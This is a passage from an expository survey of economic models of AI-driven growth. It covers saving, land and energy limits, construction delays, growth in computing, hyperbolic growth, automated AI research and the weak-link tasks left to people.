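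Real savers may not respond like this, and automation would also change who does the saving. Trammell and Korinek cite Berg and colleagues (2018), who find that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live on capital. Automation moves income from wage earners to capital owners, which should raise saving. Other economists, including Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), study the case in which retired people hold most of the capital and want to spend it. Trammell and Korinek leave open whether the saving rate would rise or fall.

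Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask how an economy would pay for automation before machines can do all the work. Part of the money comes from workers' savings, and automation may reduce the wages those savings depend on. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of capital and AI systems save enough on their own to maintain the existing machines and continue automating more tasks.

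Suppose, for example, that output is 100, of which workers earn 50, owners of ordinary capital 35 and owners of AI systems 15. Owners save 30% of their income and workers save 10%, so owners save 15 and workers save 5. If repairs and further automation cost 18, some of the workers' savings are needed to cover the cost. Once automation has moved another 20 of income from workers to the owners of AI, owners save 21, which is enough without the workers' savings. If the owners of AI saved a smaller share of their income than workers, however, the same shift would reduce total saving, and automation could run short of money before it was complete.

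Edhan and Hellman find that a further step of automation can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers output, because it shifts income towards people whose savings pay for machines. Output falls when firms automate tasks before they have enough AI workers to do them well. Each step also becomes more expensive in their model as fewer tasks remain. In the simplest version, the same yearly advance costs five times as much when 90% of tasks are automated as when half are. The paper does not estimate whether any actual economy meets the conditions it derives, but it shows how the fourth premise could fail early on, when machines are not yet productive enough to cover the cost of their successors.

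Erdil and Besiroglu raise a further difficulty. More people make an economy larger without making anyone richer, and making more copies of machines could similarly yield more of the same goods. But the human population would not be growing, so each person would have to find uses for a rapidly growing quantity of them. They answer that existing technology leaves a lot of room for this, since a country's output would be many times larger if everyone lived as its wealthiest residents do.

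### Land, energy and minerals

Investment can add machines but not land. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by giving land an exponent of its own, as in the Cobb-Douglas function. If land receives 5% of income, capital and labour together receive 95%, and once machines do all the work nearly all of that goes to capital. Growth in output is then TFP growth, written *g*ₐ, plus 0.95 times the growth of capital. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate *g*, so

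*g* = *g*ₐ + (capital share) × *g*,

which rearranges to

*g* = *g*ₐ / (1 − capital share).

This is Solow's multiplier, which is 1.5 at today's capital share. With a capital share of 95%, it is 20, so TFP growth of 1% a year leads to output growth of 20% a year. With a land share of 10%, it would be 10.

Land therefore restores diminishing returns, so growth again depends on better methods and eventually stops if they stop improving. Korinek and Suh reach this result in a version of their model where minerals have a 10% share. The slowdown can take a very long time, though. If their fully automated economy had a 5% land share, no technical progress and a constant investment rate of 56%, output would grow at 17% a year at first, 14% once capital had multiplied tenfold and 12% once it had multiplied a hundredfold.

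The multiplier of 20 also takes a very long time to take full effect. With a land share of 5% and TFP growth of 1%, the economy with *A* at 0.286, 25% invested and 5% wearing out would grow at 3.0% at first, 6.4% after 50 years and 10% after a century. Only a higher investment rate or cheaper machines would bring its growth near 20% within a lifetime.

Robin Hanson worked out an early version of this argument in 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets the exponents on labour, computers and other capital so that they add up to 0.77, which has the same effect as a fixed factor with a share of 23%. The price of computers halves every two years, the population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. While people do the work, the economy grows at 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do it, growth rises to 45% a year and the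 economy doubles every 18 months. (Erdil and Besiroglu give Hanson's figure as 40%.)

Two changes account for the tenfold rise. The multiplier roughly doubles, from 2.1 to 4.3, because machine workers, unlike people, are an input that investment can increase. The growth rate it multiplies rises fivefold, because the cost of labour now falls as fast as the price of computers. Most of the result depends on computer prices. If they stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3%, no faster than before the machines arrived. Robots contain motors, metal and batteries as well as chips, and the prices of those other parts may not halve every two years.

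Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, and they are in one respect, since he allows a large share for inputs that machines cannot replace. When he raises the other shares by a fifth, the doubling time falls below six months. When he reserves a fifth of labour's share for jobs that only people can do, it lengthens to 27 months. Other assumptions favour faster growth, because machines never wear out and investors can produce them instantly. He also cited his own projection from historical growth rates, which put a shift to doubling times of one to two years at around 2025. He stressed that the projection was very uncertain, and 2025 has passed without such a shift.

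How much land and other natural resources limit growth depends on how easily machines can replace them. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Eden and Kuruc (2024) that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not rising much. Trammell and Korinek's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and land, so the share stays constant however many machines there are. If the elasticity is below one, plenty of machines cannot make up for a lack of land or energy, so the share of the scarce input rises towards 100% and growth stops. Today's small share does not show which case is right, because an input can be cheap while it is plentiful and become very expensive when the economy needs ten times as much of it.

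There is physical room for a great deal of growth. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. They also expect rare-earth metals to last, because these exist at low concentrations throughout the earth's crust and anyone with enough energy can extract them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if each unit needed as much land and energy as it does now. Growth of that size would take less than 18 years at 30% a year and about 48 years at 10%.

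On these figures, natural limits would end very fast growth within a few decades but would not prevent it from starting. Prices would probably slow it earlier, because collecting even 1% of the world's sunlight would require machines over a large part of the planet's surface, and people already use much of the best land for other purposes.

### The time it takes to build

A chip factory or a power station takes years to build, and until it is finished it produces nothing. The formula *g* = *sA* − *d* ignores this, because it assumes that investment becomes working capital at once. If each machine takes *T* years to complete, the machines that come into use today are the result of investment *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller. In steady growth the formula becomes

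*g* = *sA* e^(−*gT*) − *d*.

With Korinek and Suh's figures, growth falls from 18% to 14% if capital such as power stations takes one year to build, to 12% if it takes two years and to 8% if it takes five. Delays reduce growth more in faster economies. If growth would be 30% with instant construction, enough to double the economy in two and a half years, and 10% of capital wears out each year, a two-year delay lowers growth to 18% and a five-year delay lowers it to 12%.

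Erdil and Besiroglu expect investment delays to matter less. In their model, which spreads each investment over a period instead of delaying all of it, delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. They argue that construction would have to adjust much more slowly than the rest of the economy to rule out growth of 30%. They also note that China's economy has sustained growth of 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years, so 30% would be only double that peak, and AI would be available to help with the building.

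The comparison helps them less than it might seem to, because China's builders could draw on existing workers, equipment and designs, while an economy at the frontier would also have to develop the robots and the factories that make them. But AI systems might shorten construction times considerably, and much of the delay in rich countries comes from permits and planning rather than construction. Nobody knows how long a fully automated economy would take to build its slowest necessary part, and by the calculation above, the answer could change the growth rate by half.

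### Workers and computing power

The US workforce grows by about 0.3 to 0.4% a year and would take roughly two centuries to double at that rate. The hardware that runs AI systems grows much faster. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth at about sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. It sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips.

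These figures cover new chips, not the total in use, but if sales kept growing at a steady rate, the total would eventually grow at the same rate. The total has grown about as fast. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, doubling every five and a half months. The second figure is higher largely because newer chips are better at running agents.

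Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents future chips could run. They base their forecast of chip production on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits it. The chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Together these agents could work more hours than all US knowledge workers do now. Slow construction of data centres could delay this growth in agents.

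MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also count improvements in software, and estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. This ratio does not show how much AI contributes now, because a quantity can grow very fast while it is still small. It does suggest that once AI's cognitive labour is similar in size to people's, AI would soon account for most of the total.

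People still run the factories that make the chips, and the money comes from an economy in which people do most of the work, so this is not yet the self-reproduction in the third premise. Chips are also only one part of the capital an automated economy would have to reproduce, and may be the part that grows most easily. If robots, mines and power lines are all necessary, whichever grows most slowly limits how fast the whole set can grow, and *A* has to reflect what all of them cost.

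Growth this fast also depends on chips taking a rising share of spending. If the amount of computing sold grows 2.5-fold a year and its price halves every two and a half years, spending on it grows about 1.9-fold a year. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on all information-processing equipment at less than 2% of GDP. Spending that started at 2% of GDP and grew 1.9-fold a year would exceed GDP in little more than six years if GDP stayed constant. Well before then, the share would have to stop rising, and computing power could grow only as fast as output, plus whatever the fall in prices adds. With output growing at 2% a year and chip prices falling as they have, that would be about 35% a year, still around a hundred times as fast as the US workforce grows.

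## Growth rates that keep rising

When machines do all the work, the economy grows at *sA* − *d*, and that rate stays constant as long as machines don't get faster at building new machines. Many of the most dramatic forecasts assume the growth rate will rise, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Economists call this accelerating or super-exponential growth. It has two forms, which look alike for decades and then diverge.

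### Two kinds of acceleration

In the first, machines improve at a steady pace. If *A*, the yearly output of one unit of capital, rises by 3% a year, the economy's growth rate eventually rises by about 3% a year too. Growth of 3% would become 6% after 23 years and 12% after 46. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots whose number doubles in one year and triples in the next. They expect inventors to concentrate on better machines once a shortage of workers no longer limits output, which would keep *A* rising. They also show that under standard assumptions people would not cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration. The growth rate rises without limit, but output on any given date remains finite.

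The second form is hyperbolic growth, in which a larger economy grows faster because it is larger. A simple example is

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − 0.03*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output today and *t* is the number of years from now. The growth rate starts at 3% and rises in proportion to output, so the economy grows at 6% when it is twice its present size and at 12% when it is four times as large. Output has doubled when the bottom of the fraction reaches one half, which takes 16.7 years. The next doubling takes 8.3 years and the one after that 4.2. Because each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years. At that point, in year 33, the formula divides by zero.

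The table compares the two with ordinary exponential growth. Each entry gives the size of the economy, starting from 1, and its continuous growth rate at that moment.

| Year | Constant growth rate | Growth rate rising 3% a year | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| 10 | 1.35 (3%) | 1.42 (4.0%) | 1.43 (4.3%) |
| 20 | 1.82 (3%) | 2.28 (5.5%) | 2.50 (7.5%) |
| 30 | 2.46 (3%) | 4.30 (7.4%) | 10 (30%) |
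| 33 | 2.69 (3%) | 5.43 (8.1%) | 100 (300%) |
| 50 | 4.48 (3%) | 32.5 (13.4%) | no value |
| 100 | 20.1 (3%) | 194 million (60%) | no value |

After ten years the two accelerating economies differ in size by less than 1%, so a decade of output data could not show which path an economy was on.

Mathematicians call the point where a formula goes to infinity a singularity. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, and Davidson lists this implication among the objections to models of explosive growth. A singularity means that nothing in the model stops growth from speeding up, so whatever stops it must be something the model leaves out. In the example, output reaches a hundred times its present size only four months before the singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu think land and energy would allow output to grow to about that size. Construction times would limit growth earlier, because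 by year 30 the economy is doubling every 2.3 years and a large power station can take longer than that to build. The last few years of such a curve are therefore worthless as a forecast, though the first 25 might still be roughly right.

### The returns condition

Whether growth accelerates depends on how much output rises when an economy doubles everything that investment can increase: machines and, through research, ideas. If doubling both exactly doubles output, the next doubling takes the same amount of time. If output more than doubles, the next doubling comes sooner. If output less than doubles, growth slows unless the population grows or another outside factor makes up the difference.

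The size of the effect follows from the two formulas already introduced. In Jones's formula for research, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Doubling research effort speeds up productivity growth for a while, and the gain then fades, leaving productivity 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. Bloom and colleagues' estimates put λ/β at about 0.32, which makes the lasting gain 25%. In the production function, doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^*a*. Doubling both multiplies it by 2^(*a* + λ/β), which is more than two when

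*a* + λ/β > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition. With today's *a* of about one third, the sum is 0.65. Doubling both machines and research would then raise output by only 57%, so growth cannot sustain itself. If machines did all the work, *a* would be one, the sum would be 1.32, and the same doubling would raise output 2.5-fold.

If doubling the stock of machines raises output 2.5-fold, investment also rises 2.5-fold. The stock of machines then grows 25% faster than before, and the next doubling takes a fifth less time. If the first doubling takes ten years, the following ones take 8, 6.4 and 5.1 years, and infinitely many doublings would take 50 years in total. This is hyperbolic growth, and it happens even though ideas get steadily harder to find.

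Growth rates can keep rising even though land is limited, because the condition for this holds for any *a* above 0.68, and a land share of 5% gives an *a* of 0.95. Land brought growth back to a constant rate in the earlier calculations because they assumed that methods improved at a fixed pace, whereas here research grows with the economy. Trammell and Korinek consider a harsher case in which machines cannot replace scarce resources. The resources' share of income then rises until the condition fails, at which point growth may slow, but they expect a long period of acceleration first.

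### More people, more ideas

On one reading of history, the world economy met this condition for thousands of years, because more output led to more people. Kremer (1993) makes this argument in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Land is fixed, so population grows until income per person falls to the level that just keeps the population stable. A better farming method feeds more people, and population rises to a new limit. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use each idea. The growth rates of technology and population are then both proportional to the number of people, which gives the equation behind the hyperbolic example above.

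Kremer's population figures loosely fit the prediction that the growth rate rises in proportion to population. A million years ago the world had about 125,000 people, and the population grew by 0.0003% a year. In AD 1 it was 170 million and grew by 0.06% a year, in 1650 it was 545 million and grew by 0.2%, and in 1960 it was three billion and grew by 2%. If ideas become harder to find, as Jones argued, the growth rate still rises with population, but a little less than proportionally. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. This second test is valuable because it doesn't rely on a single upward trend, which many other things could explain.

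In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed. About eight billion people are alive, and the population is growing at about half its 1960s rate.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, did the same for world output, with much better statistics. He used estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and a model that allows for random shocks such as plagues or bad climate. He found that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In his preferred version, the median year in which output goes to infinity is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the same model gives a 50% chance that world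 growth reaches 30% a year by 2043.

The odds of 1 in 10^69 assume that the model is right, and the chance that it is wrong is vastly larger. Recent growth is already much slower than the fitted curve requires. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. If growth starts from that rate and responds to the size of the economy as Roodman estimates, the singularity would come around 2069, more than twenty years after his median.

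World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Davidson attributes the end of this acceleration to a change in fertility. More ideas had raised output, more output had supported more people, and more people had found more ideas. But from around 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they became richer, which broke this loop. Growth at the economic frontier has been roughly constant since. AI systems could restore the loop, because higher output would fund more of them and they could find more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and thinks stagnation is plausible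 too.

Falling birth rates do not fully explain why growth stopped accelerating. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. Roodman thinks economists should be trying to explain steady growth rather than acceleration, because their theories explain accelerating growth easily but produce steady growth only when economists assume it. The steady growth of the past two centuries could therefore be a temporary departure from the longer trend.

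The strength of the evidence for this trend depends partly on ancient population data, which are very uncertain. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC and 7 million in 4000 BC. If the 5000 BC figure were really 8 million, which nobody can rule out, the growth rate before then would be about three times as high, and the population would have shrunk over the next thousand years. The shape of the early curve is therefore largely guesswork. But growth certainly sped up at some point. If the population had grown by even 0.1% a year for the ten thousand years after 10,000 BC, 4 million people would have become 88 billion.

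A more damaging objection is that growth may have jumped a few times rather than speeding up smoothly. Kremer's own figures can be read this way. Between 4000 BC and AD 1 the world's population rose 24-fold, but its growth rate was about 0.07% a year at the start and 0.06% at the end, after rising to 0.14% in between. Hanson's account, a series of eras with steady growth in each, fits this period better. The jumps between his eras vary in size. Growth became about 270 times faster with farming, 15 times faster with commerce and 4 times faster with the last era. If growth comes in jumps, the next one depends on someone inventing the right technology, and a curve fitted to past output cannot predict when that will happen. AI could be that technology, but the case for it would then rest on what AI can do and not on the historical trend.

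### When machines do the research

The loop Davidson describes needs machines that can do both production and research. Machines may take over research first, in which case *a* stays near one third and the condition requires λ/β to be above two thirds. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 is well below that, and the estimate of about 0.6, which allows for the falling average ability of researchers, is slightly below it. If extra machines are of little use without workers to run them, the threshold rises to one.

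Both estimates are based on research done by humans, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI might do better. A larger budget for human research buys more separate brains, which communicate slowly, while a larger budget for AI could buy bigger and better-connected systems. A company could also run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas expanding a human workforce means hiring less able people. The inputs to AI have also improved unusually quickly. For computer chips, λ/β is around 5, if chip research does not benefit from progress in other industries.

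They also describe ways automated research could disappoint. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, extra researchers add little, and growth has a limit no matter how many there are. Research may depend on information that only comes from using products in the real economy. Firms might also hold back on research because, when innovations arrive very fast, each is profitable only briefly before a better one replaces it.

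*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither would alone. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, counted from when software research is fully automated. As explained above, the singularity is best read as growth becoming too fast for the model to describe.

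Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three such loops and gives a probability that each could sustain acceleration by itself. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers (about 50%). Better chip designs provide more computing for the same money (about 65%). Building more chip factories is the most likely to be enough (about 80%), but presumably the slowest. These probabilities are judgements, not estimates from data.

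The software loop has had the most attention because it needs no new factories and could therefore run fastest. Its condition is harder to meet, however, because the number of chips is fixed. All growth must come from better ideas, which requires λ/β to exceed one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this is two conditions, one on efficiency and one on capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing can do on the tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so total AI research barely grows.

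Whether AI progress can sustain itself depends on how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, and research staff at leading AI companies at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 1.07. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the minimum of 2 needed for progress to sustain itself.

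Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the longest software and research tasks that AI completes half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. Based on an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. Excluding progress that came from more computing power, the return on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of one.

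Both figures are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws, which is a firmer result. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ tenfold, and better data on that rate would settle more of the question than better data on everything else combined.

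There is also reason to think 1.07 is too high. The calculation credits all the gains in efficiency to staff, but AI companies' computing power for experiments grew quickly over the same period and must have contributed. Tadepalli's model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing needed to test their ideas. If experiments limit progress, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power to run them.

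Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A strong response means that researchers and computing are good substitutes, so extra researchers can make up for scarce computing by designing better experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above the dividing line of one, which suggests that limited computing would not stop a software explosion.

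They then assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the companies' biggest models, which have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and progress from software alone would die out unless ideas got easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

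Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments each company can run constant, but the second estimate depends on that number varying. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Even if experiments do limit progress, AI research would still advance at a pace set by the supply of chips, which has been doubling in less than a year.

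### How much AI research machines do now

Most of these calculations describe what would happen once AI does most or all of the research. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their work, but their statistics differ too much to compare easily. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI automates each one, though Tadepalli notes that it has published only totals.

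Direct tests suggest that AI is much better at engineering than at research. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), many evaluations over the past year have found AI agents making progress on research tasks where success is easy to check. Those evaluations leave out open-ended research, so there is little evidence on how well AI does it. Some researchers have instead submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review, but reviewers are overloaded and their verdicts depend partly on chance.

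The article also describes a test closer to a researcher's actual job. In each of two trials, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the people who had written the paper graded the result. The agents completed all of the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both results.

Two papers are a small sample, and the result is also compatible with Tadepalli's capability condition, which depends on how quickly the human share of research shrinks, not on its current size. But until AI can also choose which ideas to pursue and judge whether they worked, the number of human researchers limits how fast AI research can go.

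## Tasks that still need people

The fastest growth rates described so far assume that machines do every task, in production or in research. But machines may take over most tasks and leave some to people, such as nursing, rewiring old buildings or choosing which experiment to run next. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to this possibility. Economists tend to think that a few slow tasks would hold back everything else.

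### Weak links

Making almost anything takes many tasks, and failure at one can ruin the rest. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) used the idea to help explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. A weak link is a necessary task whose slow output limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become.

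How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the cost of one task falls by 10% relative to the others, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the others, so its share of their spending falls. At any elasticity below one, even an infinite amount of the cheap task leaves output finite if the other tasks are held fixed. At an elasticity of one (the Cobb-Douglas case), the cheaper task's share of spending stays the same. Above one, its share rises, and enough of it can replace the expensive tasks altogether.

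*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity across tasks of 0.3, based on indirect evidence. Studies of how easily machines replace workers overall mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity across tasks should be lower, because some of the replacement in those studies happens when firms hand whole tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity below one would produce this fall as computers got cheaper, although these figures predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

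### What free work is worth

At an elasticity of 0.5, output works like the speed of a journey. The time for the whole trip is the sum of the times for its legs, and a faster train does nothing for the walk to the station. Call the output of the tasks that AI will take over *Y*₁ and the output of all other tasks *Y*₂. Total output *Y* then satisfies

1/*Y* = *c*₁/*Y*₁ + *c*₂/*Y*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that reflect how much of each kind of work the economy needs. In competitive markets, each group's share of income equals its share of this sum. If the tasks that AI takes over earn a share *x* of income, their term is *x*/*Y* and the other is (1 − *x*)/*Y*. Now suppose AI makes its tasks free and unlimited. *Y*₁ becomes infinite, its term disappears, and only (1 − *x*)/*Y* remains. The new level of output is therefore

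*Y* / (1 − *x*).

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If the work that makes up half of the economy became free and unlimited, output would double, and if 90% did, output would rise tenfold.

For other values of the elasticity σ, the multiple is 1/(1 − *x*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows how much the ceiling changes with σ.

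| Share of income that becomes free | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. This matches the table's entry for an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same change would raise output eightfold.

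These ceilings are too low in one respect, because they hold the output of the other tasks fixed. Suppose that cognitive work, other labour and capital each earn a third of income, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Free cognitive work then raises output by 50%. If the half of the workforce that used to do cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would be double its original level. If the economy then built enough machines to restore its old ratio of capital to output, output would reach four times its original level. That figure is an upper limit, because retraining accountants as electricians would take years and some would never be good at the job.

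The gain is a one-time rise in the level of output, so how fast it arrives matters as much as its size. A tenfold rise adds 8% a year to growth if it is spread over 30 years, and 26% a year if it is spread over ten. Once the rise is complete, growth falls back to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do. Growth could therefore be extremely fast for a decade even if some tasks always need people, as long as those tasks are a small part of the economy and machines take over the rest quickly.

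### Where the work piles up

In software, a gain at one stage can lead to a smaller gain in finished products. Suppose that coding is a third of the cost of releasing a program, and that testing, reviewing and deciding what to build make up the rest. If AI triples the code programmers write, the journey formula gives only 29% more releases. At an elasticity of one, the increase would be 44%.

Research can get stuck in the same way. Ideas raise productivity only after somebody has tested them, so if AI makes hypotheses easy to produce and testing stays slow, untested hypotheses pile up. The feedback loops in the last section can then run only as fast as testing allows.

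People who do the tasks that are weak links benefit. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes in his lectures that there are now more radiologists, and that they are paid more, because the job involves much more than reading scans. He expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do all the tasks, such as driving for Uber.

### How much of past growth came from automation

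Jones and Tonetti try to measure what automation has already done. In their model a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to a machine once the machine costs no more than a worker. At that point the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. If a machine's cost relative to a worker's falls by 3.6% a year, the machine does the job for half the cost of a worker within 20 years.

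TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = *h* + *s* × *m*.

Here *h* is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus any growth unrelated to either people or machines, *s* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *m* is how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP growth was 1.2% a year, *s* averaged 0.35, and Jones and Tonetti estimate *h* at −0.1% and *m* at 3.6%. People's improvement therefore contributed almost nothing. The official data already exclude gains from schooling, and Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, could write essays or invert matrices much better than a graduate in 1950.

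To separate *h* from *m*, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry. All the tasks already existed in 1950, and people could in principle do all of them. The tool then estimated what percentage of each task machines did in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti took a simple average. For private business as a whole, the average share done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The calculation assumes that firms first automated tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines,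 and vice versa.

They then estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of later TFP growth would have disappeared. TFP would have risen by at most about 12%, rather than about 2.4-fold. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell from 35% to almost nothing, and further improvements would then have added almost nothing to output. In reality the capital share was 42% in 2023, because machines kept taking over new tasks. The estimated loss from freezing automation in 1987 is 50% of later TFP growth in retail and software, and 20% in the computer industry.

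The 87% figure is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5. At 134%, productivity would have shrunk under the freeze. The January 2026 slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* used 0.5 and reported the 134%. A month later, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised a talk by Jones and Tonetti as attributing around half of past growth to automation. The figure also depends on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks. If the rate was half that, the minimum value of *m* drops from 3.6% to 0.1% a year and the result almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic and plan to repeat the queries many times. The freeze also assumes that inventors would have worked just as hard on machines they could never use for anything new, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge is unlikely.

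The qualitative finding is easier to believe. Improving machines at a fixed list of tasks brings diminishing returns, and long-run growth requires the list of tasks they can do to keep growing.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward, with machines gradually taking over research as well as production. As in the last section's feedback loops, higher output funds more research, which here also makes more automation worthwhile. Their slow simulation assumes that all machines keep improving about as fast as those in private business have since 1950, while their fast one assumes that they improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where *m* is 9.5% a year.

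In the March 2026 version of the slow simulation, growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Jones's slides from May use a newer version, in which growth is slightly higher, at 2.6% in 2060 and 3.0% in 2080. Income in 2060 is 15% above its old trend. For about 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. After that, growth explodes if machines take over everything. If people keep 3% of tasks, it eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

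In a middle case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Long-run growth then settles at 19% a year, but the economy takes more than a century to get close. The same model can therefore give forecasts of 3% growth for the 2080s and 19% for the distant future.

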